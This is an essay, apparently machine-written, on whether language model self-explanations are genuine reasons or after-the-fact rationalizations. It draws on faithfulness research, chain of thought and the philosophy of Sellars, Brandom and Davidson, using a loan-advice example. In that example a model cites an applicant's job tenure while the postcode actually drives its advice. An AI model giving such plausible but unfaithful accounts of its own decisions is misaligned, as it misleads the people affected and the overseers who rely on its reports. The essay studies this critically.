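# Giving Reasons and Generating Rationalizations: What Language Model Explanations Are

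## What are we asking when we ask whether a model gives reasons?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. People ask such models for advice, diagnoses and legal opinions, and when they ask why, the model writes a justification as readily as it wrote the answer. Researchers call this justification a self-explanation, but its nature is disputed. According to inferentialism, a school in the philosophy of language, giving a reason is a move in a conversation that the speaker must then be ready to defend. On this view, text that merely fits an answer already reached would be a rationalization, even if it sounds sensible.

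Suppose a bank employee pastes a loan application into a model and asks for a recommendation. The model advises refusal, citing the applicant's short time in her job (four months). The employee changes only the postcode and runs the application again, and the model advises approval. Repeated runs give the same two results, so the difference isn't due to chance. Was the short time in the job the model's reason for advising refusal?

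### How a model comes to write an explanation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the computation again on the longer text. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples and then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The same token-by-token procedure produces both the advice to refuse the loan and the sentence about the applicant's job. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the sentence about the job accurately describes the computation that led to "refuse".

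The order of the advice and the explanation matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, expresses the difference in formulas. Let *x* be the loan application, *y* the advice and *z* the explanation. In predict-then-explain, the model draws *y* from p(*y* | *x*), the probabilities of the various answers given the application, and then draws *z* from p(*z* | *x*, *y*), so the explanation depends on both the application and the advice. In explain-then-predict, the model first draws *z* from p(*z* | *x*) and then *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *z*). A chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, has this second form. Researchers introduced it to get better answers and only later came to read it as an explanation.

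An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, but may still correctly report what did, just as a driver can say truthfully a minute later why she braked. A chain of thought is part of the input that produces the answer, so it can influence the answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) conjectures that this makes it more likely to reveal how the model decided. This can only be a conjecture because, as the formula shows, the advice depends on *x* as well as on *z*. The postcode is in *x*, so it can affect the advice directly and leave no trace in the chain of thought.

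Reasoning models take the practice further by writing a long chain of thought before answering, which developers train them to do with reinforcement learning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls these chains "streams of synthetic text". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares two responses, adapted from real ones, to a riddle about something dark in the morning light that sits high until it is ground and dry until it is drowned. A model without a reasoning trace answered "a sugar cube" and then made every line fit, claiming for example that the cube looks dark once it is in the coffee and that people keep it on a high shelf. This shows how easy it is to justify an answer once it has been chosen. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settled on the coffee bean, which is surely right.

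### Reasons that justify and reasons that move

Four months in a job is a reasonable ground for caution about a loan. Philosophers would call it a justifying reason (many write "normative reason"), which in T. M. Scanlon's phrase is "a consideration that counts in favour of" something. It counts in favour of caution whether or not anyone has thought of it. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone actually based a belief or action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to have it. A corrupt minister may introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case the reduction in obesity still favours the tax but is not why she acted. A person can also believe she has two reasons for doing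 something and act on only one of them.

The same entry also includes reasons that explain an action without motivating it. Othello kills Desdemona in light of her supposed infidelity. The fact that he believes in it explains the killing, but he doesn't consider that fact when deciding to act. The postcode in the loan case belongs in this category, at least to begin with. It explains the advice, but nobody has shown that the model treated the address as counting against the applicant, as a prejudiced loan officer might. Whether a model can have motivating reasons at all is contested. "The factor that produced the answer" is clumsier than "reason", but it leaves that question open.

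The employee found that factor with the help of a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, also use a loan as their example. The bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have lent to the same person on £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as one that names the values of certain variables and states what result the system would have returned if those values had been different and all other variables had stayed constant. The last condition is important because if the employee had changed the salary along with the postcode, she could not have told which change reversed the decision. Such statements are hard to check for human decisions, since the same loan officer cannot repeat the decision under the same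 conditions with one detail changed. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out that with software one can easily change the input and look at the output.

Even so, the postcode test shows only that the address made a difference, not that the job made none. The model might also have advised approval for an applicant at the same address with five years in her job, in which case both facts mattered and the explanation left one of them out. To find out, the employee would have to change the length of employment and leave the postcode alone. Testing one factor at a time can also mislead when two factors are each enough for a refusal. Changing either one alone doesn't change the advice, so a careless tester would conclude that neither had any influence.

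### Faithful and plausible explanations

Computer scientists distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave these terms the meanings they now usually have. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. The short time in the job is a plausible ground for refusing a loan. Citing the postcode would persuade almost nobody that the refusal was sound, but it would be a more faithful explanation.

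Jacovi and Goldberg thought it was dangerous to conflate plausibility with faithfulness. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The loan applicant could be misled in a similar way, with less at stake. She may keep her job for two years, apply again from the same address and get the same refusal.

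Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that researchers can't establish whether an explanation is faithful by asking people whether it looks faithful. Anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation than without it isn't enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users soon make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation simplifies the process it explains and inevitably leaves out some information.

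A footnote in the same paper lists other names then in use for faithfulness, one of which is roughly "accountability". But describing a mechanism correctly is quite different from being accountable for a decision, and using the same name for both makes it easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) applied both terms to language models' self-explanations. It covered three forms: chains of thought, lists of the input words that mattered most, and statements of what would have changed the answer. In the loan case, an explanation of the third form might be that the model would have recommended the loan to an applicant with three years in her job, and the employee could test that claim in a minute.

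*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more demanding account. For a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation, the answer must depend on its steps, the reasoning must be sound, and no critical factor may be missing, though the text need not report every internal computation. The loan explanation fails this standard because it omits a critical factor, whatever a further test shows about the job. The soundness requirement is harder to accept. Barez and colleagues grant that a model can reason badly, and a correct report of bad reasoning would be faithful but unsound. It seems better to drop this requirement and call an explanation faithful when it correctly reports the factors that produced the answer.

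### Rationalizing, lying and confabulating

Unfaithful explanations are sometimes given harsher names, such as "rationalization," and these names differ in meaning. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *a theory of rationalization*, proposed a definition with four clauses. A person rationalizes a claim if she believes it, tries to justify it, comes to accept some justification as the rational ground of her belief, and holds the belief from causes very different from that ground. In one of his cases, a newspaper seller hands a customer a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices, feels lucky, and only then reflects that he sold her wet newspapers last week and that the mistake evens things out. Schwitzgebel was uneasy about the fourth clause because any belief has many causes and "very different" is vague. But the vagueness is useful because it leaves room for small mistakes about one's grounds.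 Someone who remembers hearing a piece of news from Isaura, when Isaura's husband told her, is slightly wrong about her grounds but is not rationalizing.

Two of these clauses require a mind that believes and accepts things. For models, it helps to have a broader sense of the word that doesn't require one. In this sense, a rationalization is a justification presented as the ground of a conclusion that was reached on other grounds. The model's sentence about the job is therefore a rationalization if the length of employment played no real part in the advice. Donald Davidson used "rationalization" differently, as a technical term for explaining an action by the agent's reasons, without implying criticism.

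On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. Suppose a loan officer knows that she refused an applicant because of his address, but writes that she refused him because he had been in his job for only four months. She is lying about why she refused, even if he had been in the job for four months.

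An officer who gives a false account of her reasons but sincerely believes it is confabulating. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) instead emphasizes that the account is ill-grounded, because a confabulated story can turn out true by luck, though most of her cases are also false. She imagines three people who choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say that it was the brightest. Sylvia mistakenly saw it as the brightest and chose it for that reason, so her explanation is accurate and only her belief about the stockings is wrong. Roberto confabulates, because he chose it for its position without realizing it. Swati was also swayed by position, but she takes the question "why?" as a request to say something in favour of her choice, and she does so.

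Swati's misunderstanding can easily arise with a model. An employee who types "why?" may want to know what led to the model's advice, but may receive a list of considerations that favour refusing. The list could be quite a good case for refusal, and it misleads only when someone reads it as an account of how the advice came about. Whether a model could lie or confabulate in the full sense depends on whether it has beliefs and intentions, but we can call its explanation unfaithful without deciding whether it does.

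### Two questions about one sentence

Suppose the bank passes the explanation on to the applicant. She might object that the job is not why the bank turned her down, since it would have lent to her at another address. Or she might object that a colleague who started work in the same week, with the same salary, got his loan. The first objection is about what caused the decision. In the second, she takes the stated reason at face value and expects the bank to apply it consistently, and her objection would be just as strong if the four months had been the only cause. To answer it, somebody has to point to a relevant difference between the two applicants, withdraw the reason, or concede that one of the decisions was a mistake.

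So we can ask two questions about the sentence. One is whether it is faithful, meaning that the stated factor did drive the answer. Experiments like the one with the postcode provide evidence about this. We can also ask whether anyone is answerable for the statement. A speaker is answerable if she must defend the statement, withdraw it or accept its consequences when someone challenges her. The inferentialist philosopher Robert Brandom analyses this relation in terms of commitments and entitlements. Ordinary examples without language models show that the answer to one question doesn't settle the other.

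| | The statement binds someone | The statement binds nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **The stated factor drove the outcome** | A loan officer refuses because of the applicant's short time in her job, writes this in the file, and reconsiders when a letter shows that she has been there for six years. | A diagnostic log correctly records that a server shut down because its temperature passed 90 degrees. |
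| **The stated factor did not drive the outcome** | A loan officer refuses out of dislike for the neighbourhood, cites the short time in the job, and defends that ground when the applicant appeals. | A log with crossed wires records low voltage after a shutdown that heat caused. |

The correct log is about as faithful as an explanation can be. An engineer who thinks 90 degrees is a silly limit would change the setting, not look in the log for a justification. If the manufacturer had promised that its logs were accurate, it would have to answer for errors in them, but that promise would not commit it to the view that 90 degrees is a good point at which to shut down a server.

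The officer who dislikes the neighbourhood has given a false account of his motive and may deserve blame for it. But he is still bound by the ground he gave for refusing, even though he never cared about the four months. He cannot approve the next applicant with three months in a job unless he can point to a difference between the two. If the first applicant shows that she has really been in her job for six years, he has to find another ground or grant the loan.

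The model's explanation belongs in the lower row if the length of employment made no difference, and somewhere between the rows if it made some. The column depends on who, if anyone, has to respond when the applicant brings up her colleague's loan: the model, the employee who asked for the advice, the bank, or the company that built the model. Rerunning the model with altered postcodes can't determine the column, however many times we do it.

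## What does giving a reason commit a speaker to?

When the bank cites the four months and the applicant responds by bringing up her colleague's loan, she assumes that giving a reason commits a speaker to other claims and decisions. Inferentialists build a theory of language on this assumption. They hold that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, which includes what follows from it, what would support it and what it rules out. Rival theories usually start from truth and hold that understanding a sentence means knowing how things would have to be for it to be true. Inferentialists agree that people use language to describe the world, but they think a noise counts as a description only if people can offer it as a reason and ask for reasons for it.

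### Sellars and the space of reasons

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asked what gives a simple report such as "This is green" its authority. Empiricists had traditionally treated such reports as the foundation of all other knowledge. One possible explanation is that the speaker is reliable in the way a thermometer is. Jones tends to say "This is green" when, and only when, he is looking at something green in normal conditions, so anyone who hears him can infer that something green is there.

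Sellars thought that to express knowledge, Jones must also recognize the authority of his own report. He must know that when he says "This is green" in standard conditions, there usually is something green in front of him. For that he needs the concept of green, the concept of making a report, and some idea of which conditions are standard, all of which a thermometer lacks, however accurate it is.

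It follows that nobody can know even one fact by observation without knowing a good deal else. Sellars drew a wider conclusion in section 36 of the essay. He wrote that when we call someone's state knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons", the space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describe it empirically. A neuroscientist could describe everything that happens in Jones's eyes and brain without saying whether Jones can back up his claim.

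This looks circular, because Jones needs general knowledge before he can observe anything but could only have got that knowledge from observations. Sellars replied that Jones must be able to cite past cases now, but need not have known about them when they happened. As a small child, he said "green" in front of green things out of trained habit. Those utterances resembled the reports he makes today but didn't yet express knowledge. The adult Jones can remember them and use them as evidence that he is reliable.

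Sellars was writing about knowledge. Brandom adopted much of his framework and applied it to claims in general, including false ones. Someone who makes a false claim can still be asked to justify it, even though the claim is not knowledge.

### The parrot

Brandom explains Sellars's point with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, as accurately as any human observer. He describes the difference between the parrot and a person who reports that something is red as the difference between sentience and sapience, or roughly between feeling and understanding. He adds that for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the reliable responder is an animal or an artifact. A light sensor wired to a recording of the words would work just as well.

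The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" or as a reason to think that the thing is coloured. Brandom concludes in *Articulating Reasons* (2000) that the parrot is not making a claim. Its squawk can still give a shopkeeper good evidence that the tomatoes are ripe, but the shopkeeper, not the parrot, makes that inference.

A trainer might try to fix this by teaching the parrot to squawk "That's coloured" straight after "That's red". The bird would then have two habits instead of one. Adding a hundred more would make it harder to tell apart from a speaker, and anyone who denied that it was one would eventually have to explain what it still lacked. Inferentialists answer that a speaker can move from one claim to another correctly or incorrectly, and treats the difference as important. The argument therefore depends on what following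 a rule involves.

### Following a rule and fitting a pattern

When a person follows a rule, her knowledge or belief that the circumstances are of a certain kind helps to bring about what she does. Regular behavior isn't enough, as Sellars pointed out, because then lightning and thunder would be following a rule. A loan officer who refuses everyone with less than six months in a job because he thinks such applicants are a poor risk is following a rule. A faulty web form that rejects every recent start date would produce the same refusals without following one.

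In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom uses an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein against the view that following a rule always means having it in mind and consulting it. A written rule can be applied well or badly. If applying it well always meant consulting another rule, the officer would need a rule for applying that one too, and so on without end.

Brandom argues that the opposite approach, looking only at what the officer does, also fails. Suppose the officer has refused 20 applicants, all with less than six months in their jobs and all from the same side of the river. His record fits the rule "refuse people with less than six months in the job", but it also fits "refuse people with less than six months in the job who live on that side of the river". If he now approves someone from the other side with two months in the job, he has broken the first rule but not the second. His record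 can't determine whether he has made a mistake, because whatever he does next will fit some rule that the record also fits.

Brandom's solution is to start with practice. Before anyone writes a rule down, people already treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect by objecting, correcting or going along with them. This was partly Sellars's idea too, since he suggested that a report can be correct because it belongs to a general way of behaving that a linguistic community has good reason to support. The officer's colleagues can object to the approval, and he can accept the objection or explain why it is misplaced. People can get a web form repaired, but they can't have that kind of exchange with it.

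### Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility

In a later restatement of his theory, Brandom (2018) says that a speaker who makes a claim uses her authority to make herself responsible for something. The theory describes that responsibility with two terms. A commitment is what an assertion binds a speaker to, and an entitlement is her right to that commitment. She can have a commitment without being entitled to it. Someone who bluffs about a train time, for example, had no right to say it, but she is still committed to the time she gave, and a friend who misses the train can hold her to it.

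Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, sets out the three relations between claims that Brandom defines with these terms:

- An inference preserves commitment if anyone committed to the premises is thereby committed to the conclusion. Laurier's example is "the sky is red, therefore, it is not blue".
- An inference preserves entitlement if anyone entitled to the premises is thereby entitled to the conclusion. Ordinary inferences from evidence are meant to work like this, and they usually hold only if nothing unusual is going on. From the applicant's four months in her job, the officer may conclude that her income is not yet secure, unless he learns, say, that she has a guaranteed contract.
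- Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other.

The incompatibility is called material when it depends on what the words mean and not on logical form. "She has been in her job for four months" and "She has been in her job for three years" are materially incompatible. Neither sentence contains the word "not", and their logical form alone doesn't show that they conflict, but anyone who understands them knows that they do.

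On Brandom's view, as Laurier explains it, the first sentence entails "She has been in her job for less than a year" because nobody can be committed to the first without being committed to the second. Logicians would usually explain this in the opposite order, saying that anyone who accepts the first must accept the second because the first entails it. Brandom's order of explanation makes him an inferentialist about meaning, and not just someone who thinks that people should be consistent.

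Some commitments are acknowledged, meaning that the speaker has avowed them or would. Others are consequential, meaning that they follow from what she has acknowledged, whether or not she has noticed. When the officer says that the applicant has been in her job for four months, he commits himself to the claim that she didn't have the job a year ago, even if he has never thought about it. A two-year-old letter in her file about the same job would count against what he said even if he hadn't read it. The everyday word "belief" doesn't fit both kinds of commitment well, since it is hard to say whether he "believes" a consequence he has never considered. But it is fairly clear that he will have to deal with it when somebody points it out.

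Brandom says entitlement has a default and challenge structure. A speaker is entitled to many of her claims by default, and stays entitled until someone has grounds to challenge them, typically by asserting something incompatible. If she had to defend every claim before it counted, each defence would need its own defence and no conversation would get started. Sellars had similarly described knowledge as an enterprise that "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". The challenger can also be asked for her grounds, so a child who keeps asking "why?" doesn't strip her parents of the right to say that it is bedtime. A speaker who faces a proper challenge can support her claim with another, or defer to someone else who is entitled to it ("the employer gave us the date"). If she does neither, her listeners stop treating her as entitled to the claim.

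In what Brandom calls scorekeeping, each participant keeps a record of what the others are committed and entitled to, and of what she is committed to herself. There is no official scorer, and the records often differ because each person uses her other beliefs to work out what follows from a remark. If the officer says that the applicant works at the harbour office, but she knows it closed last week, then on her score he is committed to the claim that she works at a place that no longer exists, even though he doesn't realise it. Scorekeepers can make mistakes and correct one another, so speakers aren't necessarily committed to everything their listeners attribute to them.

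An assertion also entitles other people to repeat it. When the officer tells a colleague about the four months, she may repeat what he said and refer anyone who challenges her back to him. People rely on this constantly when they pass on things they haven't checked.

### Keeping score on a refusal

Suppose a human loan officer turns the applicant down face to face while the branch manager listens and keeps score. The table shows where the officer stands on the manager's score after each step.

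| What happens | What the officer is committed to | What he is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| He refuses the loan and gives as his reason that she has been in her job for only four months. | She has been in the job for four months; this is too short for such a loan; he should refuse similar applicants. | All of it, by default. |
| She asks about the next man in the queue, who has been in his job for three months. The officer agrees that he would refuse him too. | The same, but he has now acknowledged a consequence. | Still all of it. |
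| She hands him a payslip that shows three years in the job, and he accepts that it is genuine. | Both the four months and the three years. | The three years and the general policy, but not the four months or the refusal that rested on it. |
| He withdraws the reason and the refusal. | The three years and the general policy. | Both. |

The second step shows how a reason given in one case applies to others. *Articulating Reasons* gives the example of an employee who reasons that he is going to work at the bank, so he should wear a necktie. Anyone who accepts this as good reasoning because of his job must accept it for every other employee in the same position. Likewise, if four months is too short for her, three months is too short for the man in the queue.

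The officer could still approve the man in the queue if there were a relevant difference between him and the applicant, such as a wealthy aunt willing to guarantee his loan. But citing the aunt brings a new commitment, because if a guarantor is enough for him, the applicant may ask why nobody told her she could bring one.

The officer may ask whether the payslip is really hers, and until he accepts it, he and the applicant will keep different scores. She will think he lost his entitlement when she put the payslip on the desk, while he will think he still has it. The manager may side with either. Once the officer accepts the payslip, the question of the four months is settled, but he is still committed to his claim about them until he takes it back. This is why the third row contains two commitments that can't both be right.

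The payslip removes the officer's reason for refusing the loan, but it doesn't show that the applicant should get it. It also leaves the policy on new jobs unchanged, so it doesn't help the man in the queue.

Instead of withdrawing the reason, the officer might try to repair it by pointing out that, although she has worked there for three years, she moved from a permanent contract to a temporary one four months ago. This is a new claim, and he would have to apply it to other applicants whose contracts had recently changed. Or he might look for another reason, for example that her existing debts already take up half of her salary. She can challenge that too, and he can't fall back on the four months if it fails.

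Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, argues that under Brandom's theory a speaker can lose entitlement to a conclusion by learning more, but can't recover it by learning more still. In his example, someone concludes that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, then gives this up on learning that Tweety is a penguin. If she then learns that Tweety has a jetpack, she should be able to conclude again that Tweety can fly.

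The same thing can happen with a loan. A short time in the job supports the conclusion that the loan is risky, a guarantor removes that support, and the news that the guarantor is bankrupt restores it. But if we treat having a guarantor as incompatible with the loan's being risky, then by the definition above, nobody committed to the guarantor's existence can be entitled to call the loan risky, even after the bankruptcy, since the guarantor still exists. We could avoid this by saying that only a solvent guarantor is incompatible with risk, but then we would also need to list every other exception in advance. This seems to be a gap in the formal rules, though it doesn't make it less clear what the officer ought to say when he hears about the bankruptcy.

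The table has no column for what led the officer to refuse, so it would look the same if the officer had refused out of dislike for the applicant's neighbourhood. That is a defect in the theory only if a stated reason must also be what led the speaker to the decision.

### What counts as standing by an explanation

By this standard, whether an explanation is a reason depends mostly on whether the speaker accepts its consequences and responds to challenges afterwards. She doesn't have to win the argument or foresee everything that follows from what she says, which nobody can do. The officer's reason was wrong, but by accepting the payslip and withdrawing the refusal he behaved as a person who gives reasons should.

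To withdraw a claim, a speaker has to stop relying on it afterwards. Suppose the officer tells the applicant she is right about the four months and apologizes, but that afternoon he writes to head office that he refused her because of the four months. He has said the usual words for withdrawing a claim without withdrawing it. A concession is therefore weak evidence on its own, and a scorekeeper would want to see the letter to head office. She would also want to see the next few files, because he may have quietly dropped the policy on new jobs or applied it only to people he dislikes.

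The standard also favours specific explanations over vague ones. If the bank says "She has been in her job for four months", the applicant can refute it with a single payslip. "We considered all the relevant circumstances" commits the bank to almost nothing, so she would struggle to find a document that challenges it. A more detailed explanation gives her more to challenge. The detail may also make it more persuasive, but that is a separate matter, and a detailed explanation that nobody will defend is no better by this standard than a vague one.

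### Does Brandom explain his basic terms?

All of this relies on "commitment" and "entitlement", and critics have complained that Brandom never properly explains them. In *Making It Explicit* he writes that they correspond to the traditional notions of obligation and permission, but Laurier shows that this can't be right. A person is permitted to do whatever she is obliged to do, but people are often committed to things that they aren't entitled to, like the officer after he has accepted the payslip. Permission and entitlement also differ, because a person may be permitted to do something that she has no reason to do, whereas being entitled to a claim seems to require a reason for it.

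We might explain the two terms through the notion of a reason, though Laurier doubts that this works for commitment. If you are committed to killing your neighbour because you said you would, it would be odd to conclude that you have a reason to kill him, at least in the sense in which people have reasons for things they are entitled to do. *Making It Explicit* also uses the word "reason" throughout without officially defining it. The definitions of the three relations don't mention reasons either. They describe how one commitment brings another with it or rules out an entitlement, and it is unclear how this involves anything that a speaker *ought* to do.

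Laurier means this more as a clarification than an attack, and proposes that inferential relations should connect entitlements with *acknowledgements* of commitments, not just commitments with one another. This seems to be an improvement. The officer is already committed to the claim that the applicant didn't have her job a year ago, so he doesn't need to do anything more to be committed to it. But he can acknowledge that commitment or take back the claim that led to it, and he has reason to do one or the other when someone raises it.

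In 2001, Brandom had defended his use of normative terms by comparing them to the concepts of necessity and possibility. Scientifically minded philosophers used to distrust these concepts and tried to define them in other terms or do without them, but most now use them freely. Brandom argues that this change was justified, because nobody could use ordinary descriptive concepts without already having some grasp of what is possible and necessary. For example, a person who knows what a glass is must know something about what would happen if they dropped it. He thinks a parallel argument works for norms. Nobody could use any concept without some grasp of the difference between using it correctly and incorrectly, so a theory of meaning may take norms for granted.

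This is a good reply to people who think norms are too mysterious to appear in a theory, but a weaker one to Laurier, who accepts norms as legitimate and wants to know how these particular ones work. Laurier notes that philosophers have made great progress in explaining necessity and possibility over the past 50 years or so, but no comparable progress on norms. In his response to Brandom, Gideon Rosen asked whether we understand norms any better than we understand meaning. If we don't, it is unclear what we gain by explaining meaning in terms of norms. MacFarlane also doubts that Brandom meets the demanding requirement that seems to motivate his project, which is to define notions like meaning in terms of practices we can understand independently.

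The objection is a bigger problem for the theory of meaning than for the score in the loan case. People held one another to their words long before anyone had a theory of commitment, and the applicant can, without defining "commitment," show that the officer no longer has grounds for his claim. Everyone involved agrees that the officer is the kind of being who can be held to what he says. When people disagree about whether a speaker is that kind of being, the missing definition matters more, because a definition would be the natural place to look for a test.

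## Must a stated reason be what moved the speaker?

The branch manager's score records the officer's commitments but not what led him to refuse. Many philosophers would object, because they think a person's reason for a decision must be one of its causes. If they are right, an officer who refused because he disliked the neighbourhood, and then cited the applicant's four months in her job, did not give his reason, even if the four months are a sensible ground for caution.

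### Having a reason and acting for it

This view owes most to *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, a 1963 paper that opens Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). At the time, many philosophers were convinced that reasons couldn't cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, Davidson was mainly responsible for reversing that consensus, and people now often regard the causal view as obviously true.

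Davidson held that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. In his example, he flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, described in two ways. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, so a reason explains an action only as the agent saw it.

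Someone can have an attitude and a belief that give them a reason for an action, and perform it, without performing it for that reason. Suppose a man wants to please his aunt and knows she would enjoy a visit, but goes to see her this afternoon only to get out of mowing the lawn. His wish to please her would make just as much sense of the visit as his dislike of mowing, but he went *because* he dislikes mowing. Davidson argued that this "because" is causal.

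Davidson's opponents, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a larger pattern. A. I. Melden used the example of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Once we know the rules of the road, we can understand the movement as a signal. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but the driver might know that he ought to signal and still raise his arm for some other reason, such as to wave to a friend. The pattern shows that he had a reason to raise his arm, but not whether he acted on that reason.

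Davidson's argument that reasons are causes is more a challenge than a proof. He shows that justifying an action is not enough to explain it, and he proposes causation as the missing element because we already understand how causes explain things. Anyone who rejects this proposal can offer another account of "because", though one has proved hard to find.

The officer's appeal to the four months is a rationalization in the ordinary sense because the four months aren't why he refused. It isn't a rationalization in Davidson's neutral sense, which covers only explanations that give the reasons the agent acted on.

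Davidson also thought that a fact justifies what a person did only if it helps explain why they did it. If Ann steps on Ben's toes and he doesn't notice, he can't later justify stepping on hers by saying that they are even. By this standard, the four months don't justify the officer in refusing. They may still give the bank a good case for refusing, since that depends on the applicant's circumstances and the bank's policy, which the officer's feelings don't change.

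### What a belief rests on

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have a parallel dispute about beliefs. They say a belief is based on a reason if the person holds it for that reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter describe Sam, who wakes up feeling sure that it will rain. She has seen a reliable forecast of a 95% chance of rain, but she doesn't trust forecasts and this one has no effect on her. Sam has a good reason to expect rain, which philosophers call propositional justification. But she doesn't expect it for that reason, so her belief lacks doxastic justification, meaning she doesn't hold it in the right way.

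The most common account of basing is causal. The reason must have produced the belief or must sustain it. Alvin Plantinga showed that not every cause qualifies. In his example, a man sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills his tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing her helped cause that belief but is not part of his evidence for it. Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes. This rules out seeing Sylvia as a basis for the belief, but it also means that someone who reaches a conclusion in several steps hasn't based it on the premises she started from.

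Keith Lehrer attacked the causal account in 1971 with a story about a lawyer. All the evidence indicates that the lawyer's client committed seven of eight grisly murders, and everyone assumes that he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has complete faith in tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that the client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated but valid proof that the reading is right. He follows the proof, but he also badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, and only his faith in the cards can overcome this desire. Lehrer claimed that the lawyer nevertheless knows that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, and that the proof gives him this knowledge.

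Alvin Goldman was unconvinced. The more clearly he imagined a lawyer who believed solely because of the cards, the less it seemed to him that the lawyer knew anything. Causal theorists can also question whether anyone could be like this. It is hard to picture a man who accepts every premise of a proof and sees that the conclusion follows, but would believe the opposite without his cards. We probably imagine that the proof has had some effect on him, in which case causal theorists can agree that he knows.

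Marshall Swain tried to satisfy both sides by also including reasons that *would* have caused the belief if the actual cause had been missing and the person had still held the belief. The proof then counts as one of the lawyer's reasons. Joseph Tolliver objected with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period, the time the pendulum takes to complete a swing. If she had held both beliefs without the measurement, her belief about the period would have led her to her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore seems to imply that she bases her belief about the length on her belief about the period, when she actually worked out the period from the length.

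Bondy and Carter defend Lehrer with a simpler case. Brain scientists have tampered with a lawyer so that evidence about her client's guilt or innocence can't affect what she believes. She examines the evidence carefully, recognizes that it is good, and concludes that he is innocent. Bondy and Carter think she has made a genuine inference, because she takes her belief in the evidence to be a good reason for her belief in his innocence. They hold that making an inference is enough to base a belief on its premises. They don't insist that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, since he could easily have drawn a different card. They also allow that such people may have to be exceptions, because perhaps nobody could make inferences unless evidence normally affected their beliefs.

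Their condition looks too easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this too. It would be strange to conclude that his belief that today is Tuesday now rests on his belief in God. An officer who dislikes the neighbourhood may also sincerely think that four months in a job supports refusing the loan. If thinking so is sufficient, we can't distinguish him from a colleague who never noticed the address. But a purely causal account treats basing a belief on a reason as something that happens to a person, when it seems to be something she does. Miracchi Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, describe this as a dilemma for existing accounts, because those that add a principle linking the reason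 to the belief require too much of ordinary thinkers and threaten an infinite regress.

Neither side disputes the proof. If the lawyer presents it in court, the jurors can check each step and see that his client is innocent without knowing about the tarot cards. The cards matter when we decide whether to admire the lawyer's judgement or hire him for another case.

### Making something one's reason by defending it

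Adam Leite thinks that when we justify a belief to other people, we can directly determine the reason for which we hold it, as Perrine explains in *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism*. He rejects the idea that what a belief rests on is settled before anyone asks about it, so that a person who gives her reason can only report it correctly or incorrectly. All of the accounts above except Bondy and Carter's make that idea natural. Suppose a woman has believed for years that the bakery closes on Mondays and has forgotten how she learned it. When a friend asks why she thinks so, she remembers seeing the shutters down last Monday and defends her belief by citing that. On Leite's view, this can now be her reason, even if it had nothing to do with her belief before.

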